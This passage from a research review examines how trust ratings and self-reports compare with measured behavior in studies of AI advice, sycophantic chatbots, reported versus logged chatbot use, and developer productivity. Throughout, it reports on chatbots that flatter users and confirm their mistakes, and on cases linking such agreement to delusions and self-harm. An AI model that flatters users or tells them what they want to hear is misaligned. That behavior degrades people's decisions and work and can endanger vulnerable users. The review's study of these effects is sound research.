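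These correlations aren't comparable with the 0.425 from the fact-checking experiment because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages. Each correlation therefore rests on at most 11 points, and averaging hides most of the variation between individual decisions. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. If each of these splits divided the decisions in half, the correlations across individual decisions would be only about 0.24 for accepting wrong diagnoses and 0.28 for rejecting correct ones. The differences still matter, since doctors accepted wrong diagnoses about three times as often when their trust was high.

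People rated their trust before the decision it was supposed to predict, so the order of events is clearer than in the fact-checking study. But the analysis mixes differences between people with changes in one person's trust. Someone who distrusts AI in general contributes many low-trust decisions, so the results don't show how much that person's reliance would change if their trust rose.

Srinivasan and Thomason also ran an experiment in which the AI gave reasons for its advice only when the user's trust rating was below 5. In those low-trust moments, under-reliance was 13 to 31 percent lower than among users who never saw reasons, and decisions were more accurate. Giving reasons every time did not bring similar benefits. This suggests that trust ratings contain useful information about reliance, though a group that saw reasons at random moments would have made a better comparison. The researchers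 also tried to infer trust from how people interacted with the AI, but they couldn't reliably identify moments of high or low trust. Records of behavior are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they trust an AI when researchers want to measure trust.

### When trust and reliance diverge

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports the most striking mismatch between stated trust and reliance. The study asked the hypothetical question described in the first section and also recorded whether people followed an advisor's suggestions over a series of trials. Ratings mostly tracked reliance. When participants received feedback on the answers, they rated a helpful assistant as more reliable than an unhelpful one. But in the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice on 61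 percent of the final trials. Researchers who recorded only the ratings would have concluded that people had learned to ignore it.

The wording of the question also mattered. In the fourth experiment, participants' estimates of how often human advisors made mistakes correlated with the advisors' actual records, but their ratings of the advisors' reliability and their reliance on the advisors did not. People can apparently notice an advisor's errors without changing their general opinion of the advisor or their decision to follow the advice.

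In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, used emojis and varied their response speed, and some were warmer and more sociable. Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot and played a trust game with it. Each received 100 points, which they could exchange for money, and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI chose how many to return.

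People rated the version with both sets of features as more humanlike than the version with neither, but they sent almost exactly the same number of points to each (d = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of d = 0.2. Self-reported trust didn't rise overall either. Because neither measure changed, their agreement is weak evidence that one predicts the other. The correlation between each person's ratings and the points they sent would be more informative, but the article doesn't report it.

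Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, but in Japan a version with humanlike design features that was not especially sociable lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues don't describe a matching change in the trust game for either country. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.4 or more, and they treat these comparisons as exploratory.

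The trust game also measures something different from reliance on advice. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, so sending it points meant risking them on its generosity. One rating question was whether the chatbot's information was correct, and a participant could reasonably believe everything it said about cooking but still send it no points.

Some studies that appear to link trust with reliance compare two sets of survey answers. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising an autonomous system, reports that reliance rises by 0.63 points for each additional point of trust, but participants rated their own reliance as well as their trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people how likely they would be to use a human course advisor again after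 an AI had or hadn't corrected the advisor's mistakes. Participants stated an intention but had no chance to return to the advisor. People who like an advisor will tend to give high ratings for both trust and reliance, so such correlations are likely to overstate how well trust predicts what people do.

### From proxy tasks to appropriate reliance

Researchers observed a gap between trust and advice-taking as early as 1994. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a study from that year by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about a computer system brought people's confidence in it closer to its actual reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

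In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) questioned how researchers evaluate explainable AI, which tries to show users why a system produced a particular output. Many researchers had judged explanations by whether people could predict the AI's decision, or by whether they trusted and liked the system. Buçinca and colleagues compared these tests with tasks in which people made their own decisions with the AI's help. Neither success at predicting the AI nor ratings of trust and preference showed which explanations led to better decisions.

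Researchers then paid more attention to what people do with correct and incorrect advice. In 2021, Buçinca and other colleagues tested cognitive forcing as a way to reduce overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios followed in 2023. Of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 use at least one of these ratios. Trust ratings remain common alongside these measures. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and recording whether users accept, reject or verify advice. Verifying deserves its own category because agreement rates don't distinguish a person who checks an answer before accepting it from one who accepts it immediately.

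### Do trust questionnaires measure trust?

Stated trust might predict reliance poorly because the questionnaires measure trust poorly. Researchers most often use a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. Seven of its items express trust and five express distrust. Many studies reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12, which assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust.

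Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. For example, the failing chatbot claimed that 50 was bigger than 5,000. The trust items clearly distinguished working systems from failing ones, with the system's performance accounting for about 45 percent of the variance in scores. But a single trust score fit the answers badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fit better, though they still missed one of the study's criteria for a good fit.

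Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less, but not always. Suppose one person averages 6 out of 7 on the trust items and 4 on the distrust items, and another averages 5 and 2.6. Both get a combined score of 5.17, even though the first person trusts the AI more and also distrusts it more, and might use it often while checking everything it produces.

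The split between trust and distrust may partly come from the wording. The trust items are worded positively and the distrust items negatively, and people often respond differently to positive and negative statements about the same attitude. Scharowski and colleagues cite the scores' different correlations with emotion as evidence of a real distinction. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. But the emotion questionnaire also has separate positive and negative items, so wording could have contributed to that pattern too.

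The study shows that people answer the trust items consistently and that their scores fall when an AI fails. It doesn't show that the scores predict reliance, because participants only watched videos and had no advice to accept or reject. Even a perfect measure of general trust might predict individual decisions poorly, since, by the matching principle, questions about a particular act predict it better than general questions do. Asking "How likely is this answer to be right?" should therefore work better than asking about the AI as a whole. But that question is so close to the decision that researchers would learn little from it that they couldn't learn by watching what the person does.

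### Laboratory reliance is also a proxy

Measuring reliance in an experiment avoids some of the problems of self-report, but measured reliance is still a surrogate if the concern is that people will follow bad advice about their health, money or work. In the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the tasks included identifying birds, completing mazes and judging hotel reviews. Twenty of the 22 papers recruited laypeople or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Recruiting professionals solves only part of the problem, because the task can still be unrealistic. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, for example, doctors diagnosed artificial patients for a bonus of 10 cents per correct decision.

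Low stakes may exaggerate overreliance. Checking advice takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people over-rely less when a correct answer matters more to them. An online worker has good reason to accept a plausible answer and move on, whether or not they trust the AI, but the same person might check carefully before emailing their boss.

Other features of these experiments may make overreliance look less common than it is. In Warren and colleagues' study, the evidence was on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked the links. Experiments also include a lot of wrong advice so that researchers can measure how people respond to it. The AI was wrong about half the claims in the fact-checking study and about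 30 to 35 percent of the problems in Srinivasan and Thomason's. People who see that many errors have reason to be wary. Someone whose chatbot is right 95 percent of the time may stop checking, and would then accept a larger share of its mistakes.

Chat logs record real conversations rather than artificial tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users write next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a log might show that someone asked a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine and then thanked it for the answer, but not whether they stopped taking it. Logs also rarely contain the user's own initial answer, so researchers can't calculate a switch rate.

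## What do studies of sycophantic AI show about behavior?

Experiments that measured task performance have found that people can perform worse when they rely on an AI that agrees with their mistakes. The evidence for more personal harms, such as damaged relationships and dependence on a chatbot, is mostly what people say they think, feel or intend.

| Feared harm | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
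|---|---|---|
| Unjustified certainty | Ratings of being right; confidence in an answer | Self-report, which measures the harm itself |
| Failure to repair a relationship | Agreement that one should apologize; letters to imaginary people | Intention and hypothetical act |
| Withdrawal from other people | Survey answers about time spent with others | Self-reported behavior, with no detectable change |
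| Dependence on a chatbot | Stated likelihood of returning; choice between chatbots | Mostly intention |
| Worse work and decisions | Performance on a task; choices about money | Act |
| Delusions and self-harm | News reports and lawsuits | Acts, without a comparison group |

### Quarrels and apologies

The study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, included three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The first two used vignettes (short written scenarios). Participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The strangers had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the strangers. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that had hidden instructions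 to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified.

Participants rated how right they had been and how likely they would be to use the AI for similar questions. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship, such as "I should apologize for what happened". The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on a seven-point scale.

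| | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on participants' belief that they were right and on their willingness to repair the relationship were much smaller in the live chat than in the vignette experiment. This is probably because live-chat participants knew the other person and had already formed an opinion about the conflict, while vignette readers knew only what a few paragraphs told them. The live experiment also accepted only people who remembered a conflict similar to one of four examples, so its participants may have differed from the vignette readers. The live results better indicate what happens when people ask a chatbot about their own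 lives.

Cheng and colleagues describe the effect on repair in the live study as a reduction of roughly 10 percent. The average rating was that much lower, which doesn't mean that 10 percent fewer people would apologize. The rated statements, which appear in their preprint, are about what a person should do. Someone can agree that they should apologize without planning to, so these items are further from action than a question such as "Will you apologize this week?" If the conflict ended long ago, there may also be nothing left to repair.

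The study came closest to recording behavior in the vignette experiments, where participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of people apologized or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after the approving one. This difference is large, and a written message is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale. But the recipient was imaginary and nobody sent anything. Participants also wrote the message before they rated the statements, so writing an apology may have made them more likely to agree that they should apologize.

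There was no neutral AI for comparison, so the disapproving replies could account for much of the difference. An additional experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, makes this more plausible. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective. But these outcomes aren't the same as willingness to apologize.

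### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

In the largest of their main studies, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group without one. The neutral AI's replies went through a second step that removed approving language. Participants assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

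People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). Self-report is the right measure of satisfaction, but the effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this outcome as exploratory. Three of their four primary outcomes did not differ detectably between the groups: feeling understood by other people, willingness to admit that one might be wrong, and rating oneself as better than average. The fourth was a stated preference for seeking advice from friends and family, which was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group.

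Time spent with others did not change detectably (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the change in participants' social lives was "perceptual rather than behavioral", but they measured time through surveys during the trial, so both outcomes were self-reported. With about 340 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for the effect on time runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.12, which rules out a large change but not a small one.

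Hours spent together are also a coarse measure of a friendship. Someone might see a friend as often as before but stop telling them about problems already discussed with a chatbot. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had discussed their situation enough (d = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it (d = 0.18). But they were predicting a conversation that had not yet happened. To find out whether people confide less, researchers could ask the friends, or check a few days later whether the conversation took place.

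### Certainty without accuracy

According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the experiments covered four highly polarized issues, and that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes, while models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes changed them.

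All of these outcomes are self-reports, and political questions often have no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether greater certainty is a mistake. The effect on self-image may also be short-lived or depend on the topic, since people in the three-week trial did not come to rate themselves more highly relative to the average person.

A game with a hidden rule lets researchers compare people's certainty with their accuracy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. They told an AI their guess, received another sequence and guessed again. A player who guessed that the numbers go up by two might receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule.

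Such an example can mislead even a perfectly rational player. Suppose the player considers two rules equally likely: a narrow one (even numbers that go up by two), which allows 50 sequences, and the true one, which allows 5,000. If the AI were picking at random from the sequences that the rule allows, 8-10-12 would have a 1 in 50 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 5,000 chance under the true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the narrow rule would now be:

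(0.5 × 1/50) ÷ (0.5 × 1/50 + 0.5 × 1/5,000) ≈ 0.99

The player becomes 99 percent sure of a wrong answer because the player treats the example as independent evidence, when the AI chose it to match the guess. A random sequence of even numbers, such as 14-2-40, would have ruled out the guess immediately.

Only 5.9 percent of people who played with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who received random sequences. The ordinary AI also raised players' confidence about as much as an AI instructed to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences, but even if all the dropouts had failed, about 25 percent of that group would have found the rule.

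The game provides weaker evidence about sycophancy itself. Players found the rule 8.4 percent of the time when the AI confirmed their guesses and 14.1 percent when it contradicted them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Players whose AI was told to praise them, but not which sequences to show, did no worse than those with the ordinary AI (11.8 percent). The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the flattery.

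### When ratings and performance disagree

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot that agreed with their mistaken ideas and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers scored each program from 0 percent (no better than the faulty version) to 100 percent (as good as one with every fault fixed). The programs scored an average of 49 percent with the corrective chatbot and 5 percent with the sycophantic one.

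The students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, but with the sycophantic chatbot they spent significantly more of their time following unhelpful advice. A simple measure of reliance would not have shown this difference. They also remained confident in their misconceptions when using the sycophantic chatbot, whereas the corrective chatbot reduced that confidence.

Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 percent said they noticed no difference between them. Their self-reports were still somewhat informative, because they thought they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot.

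The experiment is small, and it probably exaggerates how much students would gain from making an ordinary chatbot less agreeable. Bo and colleagues gave another model the solutions so that it could identify each student's misconceptions, then gave its findings to both chatbots. The corrective chatbot therefore had more information about the students' errors than an ordinary AI would. The result is still good evidence that an AI that confirms errors can make people's work worse without lowering their opinion of the AI.

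*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain, reports nearly the reverse. People's ratings differed, but most of what they did and thought did not. In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same AI. One version was instructed to be objective, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. In the second, 198 people revised two emails with the AI's feedback.

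| | Objective | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after repeated challenges (benchmark) | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions in which people became less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Words added to emails, on average | 15 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

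People who discussed policies rated the objective AI as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions. They also trusted it less than the AI without special instructions (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). But the version of the AI had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the final quality of their emails, as graded by another AI. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would conclude that the objective AI was worse, even though the emails people wrote with it were not detectably worse.

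The accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark in which a simulated user kept pressing the AI to accept a wrong answer. They don't show that participants received false information or would have preferred it. The emails were fairly easy to write, so the study might have missed a difference that would appear in harder work, such as the students' programming task.

### Choices with money at stake

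Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophancy changes decisions across a much wider range of situations. Their 1,510 American participants each completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating a tax bill. In 24 of the 30, the choice could affect someone's pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after a chat with an ordinary AI, or after a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

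If an AI pushes people further in the direction they already favor, the final choices of people with opposite leanings should move apart. The table shows the average gap between the two groups' final choices, in standard deviations of the choices people made without help.

| | No AI | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's points that supported the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
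| Gap between the two sides' final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary AI brought the two sides closer together, although it mostly gave people arguments for what they already wanted to do. Of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would grow. When there was a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary AI. A likely explanation is that even an agreeable AI mentions some considerations that people would otherwise have missed.

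Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this convergence. The difference between the two AIs, 0.18 standard deviations, is among the best evidence that sycophancy affects what people do. But the harm was the loss of a benefit, since the more sycophantic AI didn't leave people more divided than if they had decided alone. Self-reports would have given a different impression, because people became more certain of their decisions after talking to the more sycophantic AI than to the ordinary one.

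These results may not apply to a quarrel with a friend. Few people have much pride at stake when they estimate a tax bill, and a chatbot can offer facts about taxes that it doesn't have about the friend. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm when a decision involves a person's identity or ego. Testing this would require applying their design to real disputes and recording whether people apologized.

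### Do people go back to a flattering AI?

Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic AI more and said they would be more likely to use it again. From this, they conclude in their title that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* similarly warns that affirming chatbots can foster dependence. But people can expect to return to a service without being dependent on it. Dependence usually means that someone finds it hard to cut back, or that use crowds out other parts of their life.

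Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by having 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then choose the one they would most want to keep talking to. More than half (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who did often said it had understood them best. But the study ended after they chose, so their choice is a stated preference about a hypothetical conversation.

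After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann gave participants a similar choice between the same chatbot and a different one for a later task. They carried out one of these choices for 1 percent of participants, so each choice had a small chance of real consequences. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again if it was the more sycophantic one, although this difference was only borderline significant (p < 0.10). They also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable.

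The results are compatible because the studies used different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one that told people they were wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with two that withheld approval. Conlon and Schwardmann used an ordinary chatbot as the comparison, which was already agreeable. Naveed and Fain also found that people rated the sycophantic versions of an AI no higher than the version without special instructions. People seem to prefer a typical amount of agreement to much less, but there is little sign that they want more.

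Records of use would be better evidence of dependence if people were free to decide how much to use the chatbot. The three-week trial can't provide such evidence because participants received a bonus for completing all 12 conversations. Dropping out was one of the few choices they had, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between the three versions of the AI. Naveed and Fain counted messages and also found no significant difference between versions, but they required a minimum number of exchanges in the email study and allowed at most seven in each policy discussion.

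In a longer trial cited in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Fang and colleagues followed people who used a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it and what they talked about, but not how sycophantic it was. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. To test whether sycophancy causes dependence, researchers would need to randomly vary how sycophantic the chatbot is, let people use it as they like, and log how often they return after they are no longer paid to take part.

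### What can case reports and lawsuits show?

The most alarming claims about sycophancy concern delusions, self-harm and suicide. They come mainly from journalists, families and lawsuits, including one against the chatbot company Character.AI and a later one against OpenAI, each over a teenager's suicide. Researchers can't ethically create such cases, so experiments won't record these outcomes.

A detailed case can show what happened and in what order. If the family has the chat logs, other people can read what the chatbot wrote in the days before a death and check whether it encouraged the person or directed them to help. Even a few cases with the same pattern, such as weeks of growing agreement with a delusion, can be enough to suggest a mechanism for researchers to test and a failure for companies to fix.

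In a lawsuit, the complaint presents one side's account, and lawyers select the messages that support it. Even complete logs can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Individual cases also cannot show the rate at which chatbots cause harm. Calculating that rate requires the number of people exposed, the number harmed, and the number who would have been harmed anyway. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and 20,000 of them will develop delusions this year for unrelated reasons. Journalists find 50 users who discussed their delusions with it. These reports are consistent with the chatbot having caused none of the delusions, since all 50 users could be among the 20,000. They are also consistent with it having caused 5,000 additional cases that nobody reported.

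Exposure to sycophancy is also hard to estimate, because models differ so much. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* tested how often 17 models reversed their opinion on everyday choices when a user expressed the opposite preference. The rates ranged from 5 to 56 percent.

Researchers sometimes treat individual cases as proof of an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues write that, in severe cases, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI "has been shown" to make people more likely to harm themselves. Their source is a *New York Times* article about one teenager who confided in ChatGPT. A single case can raise the possibility that a chatbot contributed to a death, but it can't show that sycophancy makes self-harm more likely.

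*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' descriptions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some worried that constant validation could lead people to cut off relationships, and others reported losing motivation when they realized that their confidence rested on flattery. But many described the chatbot as an accessible source of therapeutic support. People who post about a chatbot aren't a random sample of its users, so counting these posts wouldn't show whether harm or benefit is more common.

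A provider's records could help estimate how often users have crises. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively sycophantic. The company could compare how often conversations showed signs of a crisis before, during and after the update. Since the same people used both versions, the comparison would partly account for users who were already unwell. However, the update was available only briefly and crises are rare, so smaller increases might go undetected even with millions of conversations.

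## How accurately do people report their own use of AI and its effect on them?

Chatbot companies can see how often people use their products, but outside researchers usually have to ask users. They also ask whether an AI sped up people's work, whether people took its advice and whether it changed their minds. Questions about influence are harder to answer than questions about use, because people have to remember what they did and also know what they would have done or thought without the AI.

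### Reported and logged use

The best evidence on how well people remember their use of technology predates ChatGPT. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that compared people's reports of their digital media use, mostly on phones, with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons with 52,007 participants, reported and logged use correlated at 0.38 (95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.42). Kraus found the same average correlation between attitudes and later behavior, even though a report of past behavior sounds much more factual than an attitude.

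A correlation shows whether heavy users report more use than light users, but not whether anyone reports the right amount. Average reported use was within 5 percent of average logged use in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Reported use was 21 percent too high overall, but the interval runs from 6 percent too low to 54 percent too high, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

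Whether people overestimate or underestimate their use may depend on the question they are asked. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited. Brief visits are easy to forget, which may explain the underestimate. Parry and colleagues found a similar difference between reports of time and frequency, though it was not statistically significant (p = 0.056).

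These errors distort findings most when they are related to the outcome under study. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy depended on their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their chatbot use more than happy people do, reported use will correlate with unhappiness even if logged use does not. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use, such as feeling unable to stop, had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use. People who say they depend on a chatbot may not use it unusually often, although their distress about it can still be real.

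Logs also contain errors. Some tools count an app running in the background as active use, and a log from one chatbot doesn't include the person's use of other chatbots.

### Comparisons with chatbot logs

Few studies have compared reported with logged chatbot use. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained, but sessions of similar length. The two sources differed much more on how people used ChatGPT. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, where one-line prompts were far more common. The typical history covered four kinds of task, while the typical survey respondent reported two.

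People may remember the request that opened a conversation and forget follow-ups such as "make it shorter". But Voncken didn't link respondents' answers to their own histories, so the similar averages don't show that individuals reported their use accurately. Half could have reported far too much use and the other half far too little.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison and covers a use of AI that people might want to hide. It studied workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Of 504 workers asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help complete a study. Donated ChatGPT histories from 408 workers showed that 68.4 percent had done so at least once.

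Everyone in the second group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63 percent of the workers surveyed, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. If the weekly users in the survey had behaved like those who donated their histories, at least 43 percent of all respondents would have used AI on a study (0.63 × 0.684).

The figure from the logs could also be too high. An AI model judged which ChatGPT exchanges had helped with a study, and the histories covered about 1,750 submissions per worker. At that volume, one false positive per 2,000 submissions would misclassify more than half of the workers who had never used AI on a study.

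To check whether people were lying, Sehgal and colleagues also ran a list experiment. Participants saw several statements and said how many were true of them, but not which ones. Some lists included a statement about using AI on a study, and the researchers used the difference in average counts to estimate how many people had done so. The estimate was 14.2 percent, not significantly higher than the 11.3 percent who admitted it directly, so fear of exposure doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low figure. Forgetting is a plausible reason, since AI assistance appeared in only 1 percent of submissions. A worker who asked ChatGPT about one question two years ago may not remember it or may not think it counts.

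People are much less likely to forget whether they used AI when researchers ask immediately. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to fill it out, and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, compared with 38.8 percent of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most of those who said yes had also triggered a check for pasted text, but some may have been clicking answers at random. The gap between the platforms could come from differences in AI use, honesty or attention.

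Chatbot companies are in the best position to measure these errors. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to their conversations, because the answers might reflect how people see themselves more than how they behave.

### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and estimated afterward that it had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer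 when AI was allowed (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent).

AI slowed the programmers down, but they believed it had sped them up. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers believed it had taken about 80.

The trial compared the programmers' beliefs about AI's effect with task times they had reported themselves. The researchers also examined screen recordings covering 29 percent of the working hours. The two kinds of self-report conflicted. Reporting the length of a task just completed requires only memory, but estimating the effect of AI requires knowing how long the same task would have taken without it, which no programmer could observe. Random assignment makes that comparison possible across tasks.

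The programmers' estimate barely changed after they had used the tools, so they may have reported their expectations more than their experience. Economists and machine learning experts predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, which were even further off.

The slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 percent among ten programmers from the first trial and by 4 percent among 47 new ones, but both intervals include zero. The true reductions were probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The programmers' beliefs about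 AI therefore affected which tasks the researchers could measure.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

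AI tools have continued to improve. In a pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That result compares two AIs, so it doesn't show how fast people would work without one. Programmers who now say that AI speeds them up are probably right, but there is little evidence on whether they estimate the size of the speedup accurately. The trial of 16 programmers is the only study METR knows of that compared such estimates with an experiment on the same people.

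### Did people follow the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, by Luettgau and colleagues, also relied on self-report. After discussing a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6 percent of people said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 percent after chatting about hobbies, and both figures could be too high.

Exaggeration doesn't necessarily inflate the difference between the groups. Suppose everyone who followed the advice says so, and a share f of those who didn't follow it also claims to have done so. If f is the same in both groups, then:

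reported difference = true difference × (1 − f)

If f were 30 percent, the reported difference of 16.1 percentage points would correspond to a true difference of 23 points. So exaggeration that is equally common in both groups makes the effect look smaller than it is.

The result would instead overstate the effect if people who had discussed a personal problem felt more pressure to say that they had acted. But the pressure would have to be strong to explain the whole effect. If half of each group had really followed the advice, 51 percent of the others in the advice group would have to have falsely claimed that they did, compared with 19 percent in the control group. Exaggeration more likely explains part of the difference. The groups also received different kinds of advice, and advice to try a new recipe may be easier to follow than advice to confront a relative.

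Participants reported following the advice at a high rate, but a few weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. They may have followed less advice than they said, or the advice may not have helped or may have needed longer to work. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking participants exactly what they did and when, or by asking a partner or friend to confirm it.

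### Influence that people don't notice

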